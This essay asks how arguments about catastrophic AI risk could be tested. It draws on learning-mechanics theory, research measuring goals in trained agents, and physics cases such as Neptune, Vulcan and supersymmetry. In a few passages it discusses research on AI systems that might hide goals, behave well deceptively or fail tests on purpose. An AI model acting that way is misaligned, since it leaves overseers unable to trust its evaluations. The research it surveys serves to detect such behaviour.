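Refuting an argument for danger only removes the worry that the argument added. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an argument raised your estimate to 60%. If the argument turns out to be worthless, you should go back to 10%, not to zero. In an online discussion, Barnett himself put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at somewhere below 20%. Kraus thinks that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

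Going below the starting figure would require evidence that AI is safe, such as a test that a dangerous system would probably have failed. As evidence of safety, Barnett and colleagues say that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched for problems and fixed what it found. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this improvement in systems too weak to resist, so it supports the optimists only to the extent that OpenAI's methods would keep working on systems that can resist.

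## The case for a measured science of neural network training

Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can test Yudkowsky's theory before it is too late. A theory of neural network training avoids that objection because researchers can test it on existing networks. Simon and colleagues think such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging and will resemble a branch of physics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, and training similarly moves a network's weights through the space of possible values, with the gradient acting as the force.

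### Why the subject suits theory

The architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the loss and the update rule determine a training run, and researchers know all four. Astronomers had to infer the law of gravity from the positions of planets, and they couldn't experiment on the planets. Researchers studying a network already know its law of motion and can repeat the run with one thing changed.

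*thoughts on learning mechanics* calls this the opposite of physics. Physicists found Newton's laws first and learned only later that these laws are a special case of relativity, for speeds far below that of light. In deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, people already know the lowest-level law. The obstacle is complexity, so they are looking for simpler laws that follow from the known one.

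Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the theory. It should be:

- fundamental, so that it starts from the training procedure and theorists eventually derive any assumptions they make along the way
- mathematical, with unambiguous statements about quantities
- predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check
- comprehensive, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights in one picture
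- intuitive, preferring a simple insight to a difficult calculation
- useful, reducing engineers' trial and error and giving AI safety work a firmer basis
- humble, stating where it stops working

The verbal argument about power-seeking agents is intuitive and would be useful if true. But it contains no numbers, so it fails the mathematical requirement and has trouble meeting the predictive one.

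### Five tools from physics

Simon and colleagues rest their case on five methods that served physicists well and have begun to work on networks.

Physicists learn a lot from systems simple enough to solve exactly, such as a weight on a spring. The counterpart for neural networks is a network whose layers only multiply and add. One example has two weights in a row, both starting at 0.1, and its output is the input times their product *p*. If the target product is *s*, the inputs have size 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then training in very small steps makes *p* grow at the rate 2*p*(*s* − *p*). Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the target. With *s* = 3, the product reaches half its target after 0.95 units of time, but with *s* = 1 it takes 2.30. Given suitable data and starting weights, larger networks of this type learn many patterns independently in this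 way, the strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple things before complicated ones.

Physicists also take limits. The ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many molecules, and it works well for the air in a tyre. Theorists of learning imagine layers with infinitely many neurons (the units that make up a layer) and find two kinds of training, depending on how they scale the network's output. In "lazy" training each weight barely moves, which makes the mathematics solvable, but the network learns to pick out new features of its inputs only in "rich" training. Small networks show the same contrast. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons learned to copy a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons gathered around the three they were copying, but at a multiplier of 30 they hardly moved, although the loss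 still fell.

Many laws of physics began as regularities that nobody could explain, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did before Newton. Scaling laws are the best-known regularities of this kind in neural networks, and no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents for realistic cases. Simon and colleagues warn that most quantities one could plot don't seem to follow any simple law.

A fourth method is to study a system's settings without solving for its whole behaviour. An engineer can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without calculating every eddy, using a single number computed from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. The settings of training are called hyperparameters, and they include the step size and the number of examples used in each step. If you double both and take half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same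 path. Similar reasoning lets engineers tune some settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

The fifth is to look for behaviour that very different systems share. Magnets and boiling liquids, for example, behave alike near certain critical points. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. The explanation can't depend much on the details in which the generators differ, so it may be simple.

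### Concessions and objections

Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Each solvable model captures only part of what real networks do, and they expect that working up from these models to large language models will take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of particular parts of the training process, such as the choice of step size.

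Some people point out that decades of effort have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that far more people now study it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree with those who want a theory of data that one is needed, but as well as a theory of training, not in place of it. Others expect AI to understand itself before we do. Simon and colleagues answer that people will have to oversee AI systems unless we trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow would help.

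*Quick Paper Review* finds a stronger case for some theory than for a useful one. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters had already found, rather than predicting new ones. The main exception is the method for reusing settings across network sizes, which the critic thinks engineers could have found by experiment or with rough toy models. A commenter replied that, since sophisticated theory has so much trouble connecting with the best language models, the missing piece is probably in the data. The critic answered that theorists had good reason to look there by 2016, when researchers showed that networks can memorize randomly assigned labels. The same networks and training method generalize well on real data, so the method alone can't explain why they generalize.

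Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes a related complaint in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, that it is rarely clear from theorems about idealised networks what to measure in a real one. He asks theorists to derive a "signature", a pattern that should appear in a modern network if the idea is right, and then to design an experiment to look for it. The theory of lazy training has such a signature: early in training, a real network should closely match its solvable version, more so the wider it is, and the match should fade as the network learns features. Experimenters looked for this pattern and found it.

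### From loss curves to goals

None of this concerns what goals a trained agent will have. Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into three levels, which they liken to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, is the biology. They place goals in the psychology, the level farthest from their own.

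A low training loss doesn't determine how a network will generalize. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well in training but work differently inside, and so generalize differently. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that learns to go to the cheese and one that learns to go to the corner earn the same reward in training, but different rewards once the cheese is moved.

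To cover goals, the theory would need a way to measure them and a rule that predicts the measurement from the details of training. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that any science of AI should forecast a model's properties before training finishes, and ideally before it starts.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, have a rule of this sort for agents that learn from rewards, although what they measure isn't quite a goal. For an idealised learner that has seen *n* episodes, they prove that the way of behaving with the lowest value of this sum tends to win:

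*n* × regret + complexity × log *n*

Regret is how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. Complexity is low when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. Suppose heading for the corner has 0.1 more regret than heading for the cheese, but 20 less complexity. Heading for the corner is then favored until *n* ÷ log *n* reaches 200, where *n* is the number of episodes. This happens at about 1,460 episodes.

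They predicted that real training would also go in stages, with complexity rising whenever regret suddenly fell. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. The mouse first moved up and left wherever the cheese was, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped and complexity rose at each change, as predicted. But nobody has proved how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent, and the complexity of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the agent's goal.

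Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured something closer to a goal. They trained 298 agents to reach particular objects in small mazes, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. Next they put each agent in new mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first. Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they found that they could give each object a single score for each agent and, for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, correctly predict which object the agent would choose more often. This modestly supports the idea that trained agents come close to having a ranking of outcomes, which the theorem about gambles requires.

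Brown and Young then predicted the choices from the training history. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, adds the two to get an object's value, and simulates how training changes them. It has 57 adjustable numbers across all the agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. If every value starts at zero, the fitted model implies that an agent trained on red crosses will value a blue cross about 63% as much as a red one, and a red ring about 25% as much. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. So there is an observable for goals and a rule that predicts it, at least for one kind of network in one kind of maze. Nobody knows which features would replace colour and shape in an agent that runs a business.

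In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest equivalent for language models. They trained copies of four models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' choices in written scenarios where two values conflict. They measured increases as a share of the remaining gap, so a model that sided with honesty in 60% of its scenarios before training on another value and 80% afterwards had closed half the gap. They tried to predict these changes before training by comparing the models' internal activity when a response supported a value with their activity when it opposed that value. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and about 0.89 was the most this type of method could reach. Comparing written descriptions of the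 values gave a correlation of only 0.05, so the values' meanings in English were almost no help in predicting the changes.

Other proposed measures concern whether a system pursues anything consistently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. An agent that could build a 50 cm tower but builds a 40 cm one scores 0.75 if random choices would give 10 cm. The score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities on a task someone gave it, not what it would do unasked. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into a consistent part, like the error of a clock that is always ten minutes fast, and an inconsistent part, like that of a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. In its synthetic test, the inconsistent part came to dominate as models grew. That counts against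 the picture of a capable system steadily pursuing one wrong aim, though a consistent error can also come from a false belief rather than a wrong aim.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no such measure is objective, because each one measures only how well some formal model of goals fits a system. That seems true, but a measure still serves as an observable if different researchers get the same number and it predicts behaviour they haven't yet seen, as the scores did in the mazes.

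More seriously, a system with bad goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, to serve those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behaviour with measurements of the network's internal states. But internal signs can mislead too. Researchers had reported a sudden change inside the network when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misbehaviour, but the internal change didn't consistently accompany it.

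*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for a statistic that shows when a system is hiding a goal different from the one it was trained on. This is the observable that matters most to the argument about dangerous agents. The agenda also asks whether scaling laws could forecast when that statistic would spike, and lists both among questions with no known earlier work.

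## What successful predictions in physics had, and which failures had it too

Studying only the famous successful predictions in physics can't show why they succeeded, because failed predictions may have had the same strengths. Comparing a success with a failure that used the same method is more useful.

### One astronomer, two planets

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's law implied. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet had to be, and sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position.

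Le Verrier later worked on Mercury, whose orbit was also shifting in a way the known planets couldn't explain. By 1859 he had concluded that another planet, or a group of asteroids, must lie between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan, but decades of searching never confirmed it. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

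When a planet strays from its calculated orbit, either there is an unknown body nearby or the law of gravity is slightly wrong, and astronomers can't determine which from the calculation alone. Uranus strayed because of an unknown body, but Mercury strayed because the law was wrong, by an amount that matters only close to the Sun. Le Verrier had more reason for confidence about Mercury, since he had already been right about Uranus. But his prediction for Mercury was a group of asteroids, which has no single position, so an astronomer who found an empty patch of sky hadn't refuted it.

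### The Higgs boson and the missing superpartners

The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. In the 1960s its builders needed a way to give particles mass without making the theory inconsistent, and their solution implied a new particle, the Higgs boson. Mättig and Stöltzner explain in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* that the theory left only the particle's mass open and that, for any given mass, it determined how the particle would form and decay. By 2010, experiments had narrowed the mass to between 114.4 and 157 GeV (a proton is about 1 GeV). In 2011 physicists were still rather undecided about whether the particle would be found, but in 2012 two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva, detected it at about 125 GeV.

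Many physicists expected the LHC to find other new particles too, because of an argument from *naturalness*, the idea that a theory shouldn't depend on an enormous coincidence among its numbers. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, set out the argument shortly before the LHC started. In quantum theory, short-lived "virtual" particles constantly appear in empty space, and their effect on the Higgs boson adds to the square of its mass:

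added mass² = κ × Λ²

Here Λ is the highest energy at which the theory still holds, and κ is about 0.03. If the Standard Model holds up to 1,000 GeV, or 1 TeV, the addition is equivalent to a mass of about 170 GeV, similar to that of the Higgs boson. If it holds up to the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes important for particles, other contributions must cancel the addition to about one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide.

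The theory allows such a cancellation, but physicists who found it hard to believe concluded that the Standard Model must stop working near 1 TeV, where new particles would keep the addition small. Their favourite candidates came from supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a superpartner. The superpartners' contributions cancel those of the ordinary particles, but the remainder grows with the superpartners' masses. Superpartners much heavier than 1 TeV would therefore require an unlikely cancellation again.

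Similar reasoning had worked before. *Naturalness* (Craig, 2022) separates the predictions this reasoning made from the cases where physicists already knew the answer. For example, the difference in mass between charged and neutral pions implies that something new should appear by about 0.85 GeV. A particle called the rho meson does appear at 0.775 GeV, but physicists knew about it before anyone made the argument. In 1974, however, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the properties of kaons, another family of particles, to predict that the undiscovered charm quark would have a mass of no more than about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found it the same year at about 1.2 GeV.

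The argument had also failed badly when applied to the energy of empty space. There it implies that known physics should break down at a few thousandths of an electronvolt, around a trillionth of the energy at which Gaillard and Lee's argument worked. Giudice discussed this failure in 2008 and wondered whether the argument would also fail for the Higgs boson.

Gaillard and Lee also had a starting point that later theorists lacked. Other physicists had already proposed the charm quark and worked out its effect on the calculation, so Gaillard and Lee needed only its mass. Theorists working on the Higgs boson had to use naturalness to show that there was anything new to find, and supersymmetry was only one of several proposals for what it might be. *QFT without infinities and hierarchy problem* (2021) rejects that step, arguing that the Standard Model is consistent far beyond the Planck energy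 without any new particles and that the failure of naturalness is therefore unsurprising.

To test the argument, physicists first had to decide how large a coincidence was too large. *Upper Bounds on Supersymmetric Particle Masses* (Barbieri and Giudice, 1988) offered limits that could "test (or disprove)" supersymmetry at low energies. The usual measure is how much the square of the Z boson's mass would change if one of the theory's inputs changed by 1%. A change of 10% counts as a tuning of one part in ten, about the most Barbieri and Giudice would accept. They concluded that some superpartners should be lighter than 100–200 GeV, though others could exceed 1 TeV.

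LEP, the accelerator that preceded the LHC in its tunnel, started in 1989 and had found no superpartners by 1995. *The Practice of Naturalness* (Borrelli and Castellani, 2019) describes how theorists then loosened the criterion for naturalness. Barbieri and Giudice had wanted observable properties to be stable when the inputs changed slightly. In 1995 Anderson and Castano asked only that they be "not unusually unstable", which raised the limits enough to fit LEP's results. Anderson and Castano (1994) had already calculated that supersymmetry could be natural even if LEP's next phase and the American Tevatron accelerator found nothing.

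The new limits were still specific enough for experiments to prove them wrong. Dimopoulos and Giudice (1995), in *Naturalness Constraints in Supersymmetric Theories with Non-Universal Soft Terms*, relaxed one of the standard assumptions and found that many superpartners could then be much heavier, but the gluino and the top squark still had to be lighter than about 400 GeV.

Experts disagreed about what the LHC would find. Giudice (2017) recalls in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* that the theorist Guido Altarelli told colleagues over breakfast in 2003 that it would find nothing except the Higgs boson. The Nobel laureate David Gross told the CERN Courier that he expected supersymmetry. In August 2008, *What Will the LHC Find?* by the physicist Sean Carroll gave the Higgs boson a 95% chance of discovery within five years of the first data and supersymmetry a 60% chance.

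Experimenters have found no superpartners. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that ATLAS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, has excluded gluinos with masses up to 2.25 TeV and top squarks up to 1.23 TeV. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reports limits of 2.35 and 1.45 TeV from the other, CMS. These limits depend on assumptions about how the particles decay, but both gluino limits are more than five times the 400 GeV that theorists once thought natural.

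Giudice, a defender of naturalness, wrote in 2008 that the criterion would fail if the LHC found nothing new linked to the TeV scale. Craig, another defender, wrote in *The State of Supersymmetry after Run I of the LHC* (2013) that a few years without a discovery at the LHC's higher energy of 13 TeV would strongly disfavour even convoluted versions of supersymmetry near the TeV scale. Those years have passed, and in 2022 Craig still thought naturalness was worth pursuing as a strategy, though he accepted that experiments had ruled out some of its most appealing solutions.

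Others have moved the limits again. *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) argues that supporters of supersymmetry need not despair, since partners of the top quark weighing 2–5 TeV would need a tuning of only about one part in ten. *Can blind spots save neutralino dark matter in natural supersymmetry models?* (2026) describes a version that rules out gluinos light enough for the LHC to have found, and offers this as a reason why nobody found them. This explanation accommodates a result that was already known. New data will take a while, because CERN has shut the LHC for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030, as Conover (2026) reports in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*.

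### Two more cases

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through a medium called the ether, and that the Earth's motion through it should make the speed of light depend slightly on direction. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument in which this effect should have shifted a pattern of light and dark bands by about 0.4 of a band, but they saw almost no shift. Giudice cites their experiment as proof that failing to find something can overturn an established principle.

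In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6 °C. He knew that the gas absorbs heat radiation, and he had rough measurements of how much. The Earth has since warmed as carbon dioxide has built up, so he was right about the direction, but his figure was almost twice the best current estimate of about 3 °C.

| Case | Had the law been tested elsewhere? | Observable, and how narrow | Mechanism | Rivals | Time to test | Result |
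|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes, very precisely, on the other planets | A planet at a stated point in the sky | Known: gravity | Newton's law fails far from the Sun | One night | Found within 1° |
| Vulcan | Yes, the same law | A planet or asteroids inside Mercury's orbit | Known: gravity | Newton's law fails near the Sun | 56 years | Not there |
| Higgs boson | Yes, precisely, on other particles | One particle at 114–157 GeV, with known decays | Worked out in detail but unobserved | Several Higgs bosons, or a composite one | About 50 years | Found at 125 GeV |
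| Superpartners | Quantum theory yes; naturalness had a mixed record | New particles near or below 1 TeV, with a movable limit | Proposed, but unobserved | No new particles, or different ones | 38 years since the 1988 limits | None so far |
| Ether | Yes, the wave theory of light | A shift of 0.4 of a band | Assumed: nobody had detected the medium | The Earth drags the ether along | Days, once the instrument was ready | Almost no shift |
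| Arrhenius | Yes, but only roughly | 5–6 °C for a doubling | Known: absorption of heat | Water vapour already absorbs the heat | About a century | Right direction, too high |

### What makes a success impressive

The American psychologist Paul Meehl held that a theory earns credit mainly by predicting facts that would be improbable if it were false, a principle he named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* retells his example about the weather. A theory that correctly predicts some rain next April won't impress anyone. One that correctly names the five days when it will rain is more impressive, and one that also gives the millimetres for each day deserves serious attention. If exactly five of April's thirty days are wet and every combination is equally likely, someone guessing has one chance in 142,506 of naming all five.

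Meehl said such a success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory had nothing to do with it. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of his 1990 paper of the same name, quotes the phrase and notes that he also gave theories credit for near-misses. Arrhenius's figure was a near-miss. He could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, or found that carbon dioxide hardly mattered.

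Meehl thought that better measurement made theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology, his own field. A theory in physics predicts a specific value, so a more accurate measurement leaves less room for error. Psychologists usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Any two groups differ at least slightly, so a large enough study will find a difference, and a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of predicting its direction correctly.

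Likelihood ratios show how much this matters. Planets stay close to the ecliptic, a circle around the sky. If Neptune could have been anywhere on that circle, the chance of finding it within one degree of the stated place was about 2 in 360. If Le Verrier's theory was true, finding it there was nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio was close to

1 ÷ (2/360) = 180

This ratio is approximate. Even a true theory could have produced a position more than a degree off, and if the chance of that was one half, the ratio falls to 90. But if the theory was false, there might have been no planet to find, which would raise the ratio.

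A verbal prediction might have an even chance of coming true under rival theories. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, if the theory being tested makes the result certain, and lower if it makes the result only likely. Someone who gave the theory a 10% chance of being true would raise that to at most 18% after such a success, but to 95% after a success like the prediction of Neptune.

A theory that makes only verbal predictions can compensate for the weaker evidence from each one by making many of them. Seven successes with a likelihood ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 128, and eight give 256. The ratios multiply this way only if the successes would be independent of each other if the theory were false. If rival theories gave each of the six kinds of AI misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list a 50% chance, the combined ratio for the list would be at most 64. It would be much lower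 if a single cause unrelated to their theory, such as careless training, could produce several of them.

The limit of 2 comes from the even odds. A verbal prediction can have a much higher ratio if it is unlikely under rival theories, up to 20 if they give it only a 5% chance. Precision helps only as far as it separates the rivals. *Heads I win tails you lose* (2015) recounts that astronomers measuring the bending of starlight in 1919 mainly had to distinguish three values: 0, 0.87 and 1.75 arcseconds.

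Supersymmetry made one fairly precise prediction that came true. Mättig and Stöltzner point out that it was the only extension of the Standard Model to set a firm upper limit on the mass of the Higgs boson, at about 130 GeV. Suppose the Standard Model alone made every mass from 114.4 to 157 GeV equally likely. The chance of a mass below 130 GeV was then about 37%, and on that assumption the discovery at 125 GeV favours supersymmetry over the Standard Model alone by a factor of about 2.7. The limits from natural supersymmetry were too low. *Naturalness Lowers the Upper Bound on the Lightest Higgs boson Mass* put the limit at 120 GeV without significant tuning, and at 108 GeV in the most natural cases.

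The failure to find superpartners is stronger evidence. Carroll's 60% chance of finding them would follow from a two-thirds chance that light superpartners existed and a 90% chance of finding them if they did. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the chance that they exist from two-thirds to 17%.

Even a prediction with a high ratio can succeed by luck. Percival Lowell applied Le Verrier's method to apparent remaining irregularities in the orbits of the outer planets. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of two places Lowell had suggested. The chance of landing that close to either place is about 24 in 360, which gives a ratio of 15. But after astronomers discovered Pluto's moon in 1978, they could calculate that Pluto's mass was far too small to have caused the irregularities.

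### Whether a false prediction gets caught

Vulcan, the ether and the superpartners all drew on thoroughly tested physics, so a tested background theory doesn't guarantee a true prediction. A more modest conclusion is that tested laws and precise observables ensure that people find out when a prediction is false. The ether fits this best, because Michelson and Morley knew how large an effect to look for and soon found that it wasn't there. But other physicists kept the ether theory for years by proposing that objects shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect.

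It took 56 years to settle the question of Vulcan, partly because small, scattered asteroids were hard to rule out. Astronomers stopped looking for it because relativity explained Mercury's orbit better. Without relativity, some of them might have kept looking.

The superpartners show how a precise limit can become vague. Borrelli and Castellani found three conflicting definitions of naturalness from around 1980. One theorist required that small changes to a theory's inputs not change its results much, another allowed a number to be tiny only if setting it to zero made the theory more symmetrical, and a third wanted quantum corrections no larger than the measured values. They argue that this vagueness was useful while everyone believed in the naturalness problem, since theorists could choose the definition that favoured their own models, and that it became an embarrassment only when the LHC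 found no superpartners.

A search can expose a false prediction only if the range of acceptable results is fixed beforehand and the search covers all of it. The simplest Higgs theory met both conditions. It was consistent only if the particle was lighter than about 800 GeV, and by 2010 the LHC could search the whole range that earlier measurements still allowed. If physicists had found nothing there, the theory would have been in serious trouble. A group of physicists tried to hold supersymmetry to a similar standard by betting on it with a ten-year deadline. According to Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet*, the deadline passed without a discovery, and the winners extended the bet to June 2016 because they thought the LHC's late start had made the test unfair.

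People can also agree that a prediction failed but disagree about what to give up. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) distinguishes a theory, which makes specific predictions, from the broader framework that led people to it. It says a failed theory should also count against its framework. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) describes the LHC's results as an ordinary scientific disappointment, in which a reasonable expectation turned out wrong. It argues that physicists talked of a crisis because they had trusted naturalness far more than the argument justified.

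To measure how unlikely a coincidence is, physicists have to compare our world's numbers with all the others it might have had. Giudice had already admitted in 2008 that nobody knows what this "theory space" looks like. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost all paths from superhuman AI lead to disaster has the same problem, because nobody knows what the space of possible paths looks like. Physicists at least had a formula and a machine that could search near 1 TeV, and many of them still expected particles that weren't there.

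## Whether explaining known facts counts as much as predicting new ones

Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein explained it with general relativity, but experts later came to regard it as better evidence for the theory than the bending of starlight, which he had predicted. Expected utility theory has made few predictions, and Yudkowsky defends it mainly by the facts it explains about people and natural selection. If those facts support it as well as Mercury's orbit supported relativity, the shortage of predictions hardly matters.

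In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence. But he said people tend to overestimate how much the data favour a theory that fits them elegantly, and that falsifiable predictions are close to the only reliable safeguard against this.

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether predicting new facts supports a theory more than explaining known ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes suggested that prediction seems to matter because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it. He thought those reasons made the theory stronger regardless of when it was proposed.

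### What counts as new

The philosopher Eric Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes three things people have meant by calling a successful prediction "novel":

- *Nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory.* The bending of starlight was new in this sense, but Mercury's orbit was not.
- *The theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact.* Some philosophers thought Mercury's orbit qualified, until historians found a 1915 letter suggesting that Einstein had used it in choosing his equations.
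- *No rival theory explains the fact.* Mercury's orbit qualifies, because astronomers who kept Newton's law could explain it only with implausible extra assumptions.

Barnes thinks it absurd that a fact's date of discovery could change how strongly it supports a theory. Nobody would deny that novel facts are better evidence if "novel" means that no rival theory explains them. He is more interested in whether a fact counts for more when the theorist didn't build the theory to fit it. If it does, scientists have to know what a theory's author knew and intended before they can judge the theory, which seems odd.

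Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to fit the result, and then publicly predicts that result. Most people would say she cheated. But her theory and data might be exactly the same as those of an honest colleague who made a real prediction, so it isn't obvious what she has lied about other than when she ran the experiment.

### A hundred coin tosses

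*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses an example to argue that predicting new facts counts for more than explaining known ones. A woman watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, which look random, and then predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. A man writes down 100 outcomes before anyone tosses the coin. His first 99 all turn out to be correct, and his last is also heads. Both lists are the same and fit the same 99 results, but the people Maher asked thought that the woman had about an even chance of being right about the last toss and that the man was almost certain to be right.

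Maher's explanation is that the man's success is evidence that he has a reliable method. Suppose you begin by giving him one chance in a million of having a perfect method, and assume that otherwise he is guessing. A correct call is certain if he has the method and has a chance of one half if he doesn't, so each one doubles the odds that he has it:

- after 20 correct calls, the odds are about even
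- after 30, they are about 1,000 to 1
- after 99, they are more than 10²³ to 1

The woman could have read out her 99 results whether or not she had a method, so the results have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her forecast for the last toss is still only a guess.

This argument works only if you are unsure how the man makes his predictions. If you were certain that he was guessing, you would give his last call an even chance whatever his record. It also matters how you found him. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, points out that if enough computers each print a different sequence, one is certain to match the tosses. For 20 tosses, 1,048,576 computers would be enough, and the one that matched would still have only an even chance of predicting the next toss correctly.

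The philosopher Marc Lange replied to Maher by changing the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Then it makes little difference whether somebody called the tosses in advance or watched them first, because either way we expect the pattern to continue. The order of events is the same as in Maher's example, so the order alone can't explain why calling the tosses in advance mattered there.

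Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list is a collection of separate claims, so checking 99 of them gives no evidence about the last. When the man gets all 99 right, we conclude that something we hadn't noticed connects them. When the tosses alternate, the connection is obvious. The observers also had different amounts of freedom. The woman could have written a list to match any results, but someone who says that the tosses alternate can choose only which side comes up first. A fair coin would produce 99 alternating tosses about once in 3 × 10²⁹ attempts.

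John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher never shows that the order of theory and evidence matters in science. Samuel Schindler accepts a different objection in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, which is that coin examples impress us because we think nobody can predict a fair coin, but scientists rarely predict things that had seemed unpredictable in principle.

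### Predictions as evidence about people

Maher's argument still seems right when we can't see how someone reached a conclusion. Barnes gives the example of choosing between two financial advisers whose accounts both explain the last five years of price changes in detail. One gave his account before the five years began, and the other gave hers afterwards. Most people would hire the one who predicted the changes.

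Barnes thinks that what matters is a person's reasons for endorsing a theory, regardless of how she arrived at it. If a competent person endorses a theory before seeing some piece of evidence, she presumably has other reasons for believing it. When the evidence turns out as the theory implies, it supports those reasons too, and so makes her more credible. Evidence she already had when she endorsed the theory can't do this. The effect is greater if she was more confident beforehand, and smaller for an observer who can examine all her reasons directly.

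This suggests that Ngo was right to ask Yudkowsky for predictions. Yudkowsky told him that much of what he knows comes from long practice in applying deep generalizations to new cases, and that trying to convey this to other people felt doomed. A record of successful predictions could give the most support to reasons that other people can't examine.

### Mercury and starlight

General relativity lets us see how scientists weigh explanations of known facts against predictions of new ones, because it provided both. According to Lumen Learning's *Tests of General Relativity*, the theory implied that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun should shift by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, very close to the discrepancy already known. During a 1919 eclipse, astronomers carried out the first successful test of its prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

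In *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (1999), the historian Stephen Brush compared what scientists wrote about light bending and Mercury's orbit. In the first two or three years after 1919, most physicists who commented gave the two results equal weight. Those who preferred light bending did so because they thought the data were more definitive. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, because astronomers could measure it more accurately and it tested a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly said that light bending was better evidence because Einstein had predicted it.

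Brush even thinks the long history of the Mercury problem helped Einstein's case. Theorists had spent decades trying to solve it with Newton's laws, so a better rival explanation seemed unlikely. But hardly anyone had thought about light bending, so a rival explanation for it might still have turned up. Einstein's supporters could not plausibly say there was none until about ten years later.

But the eclipse prediction did more to persuade physicists than Mercury's orbit had. Earman and Glymour (1980) found that British physicists knew before 1919 that Einstein had explained the orbit, but still were not inclined to accept his theory. Brush agrees that the eclipse results forced scientists to take relativity seriously, but he attributes this mostly to publicity. He also admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the two results differed in more than their timing. Even if the prediction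 was more persuasive, it need not have been stronger evidence.

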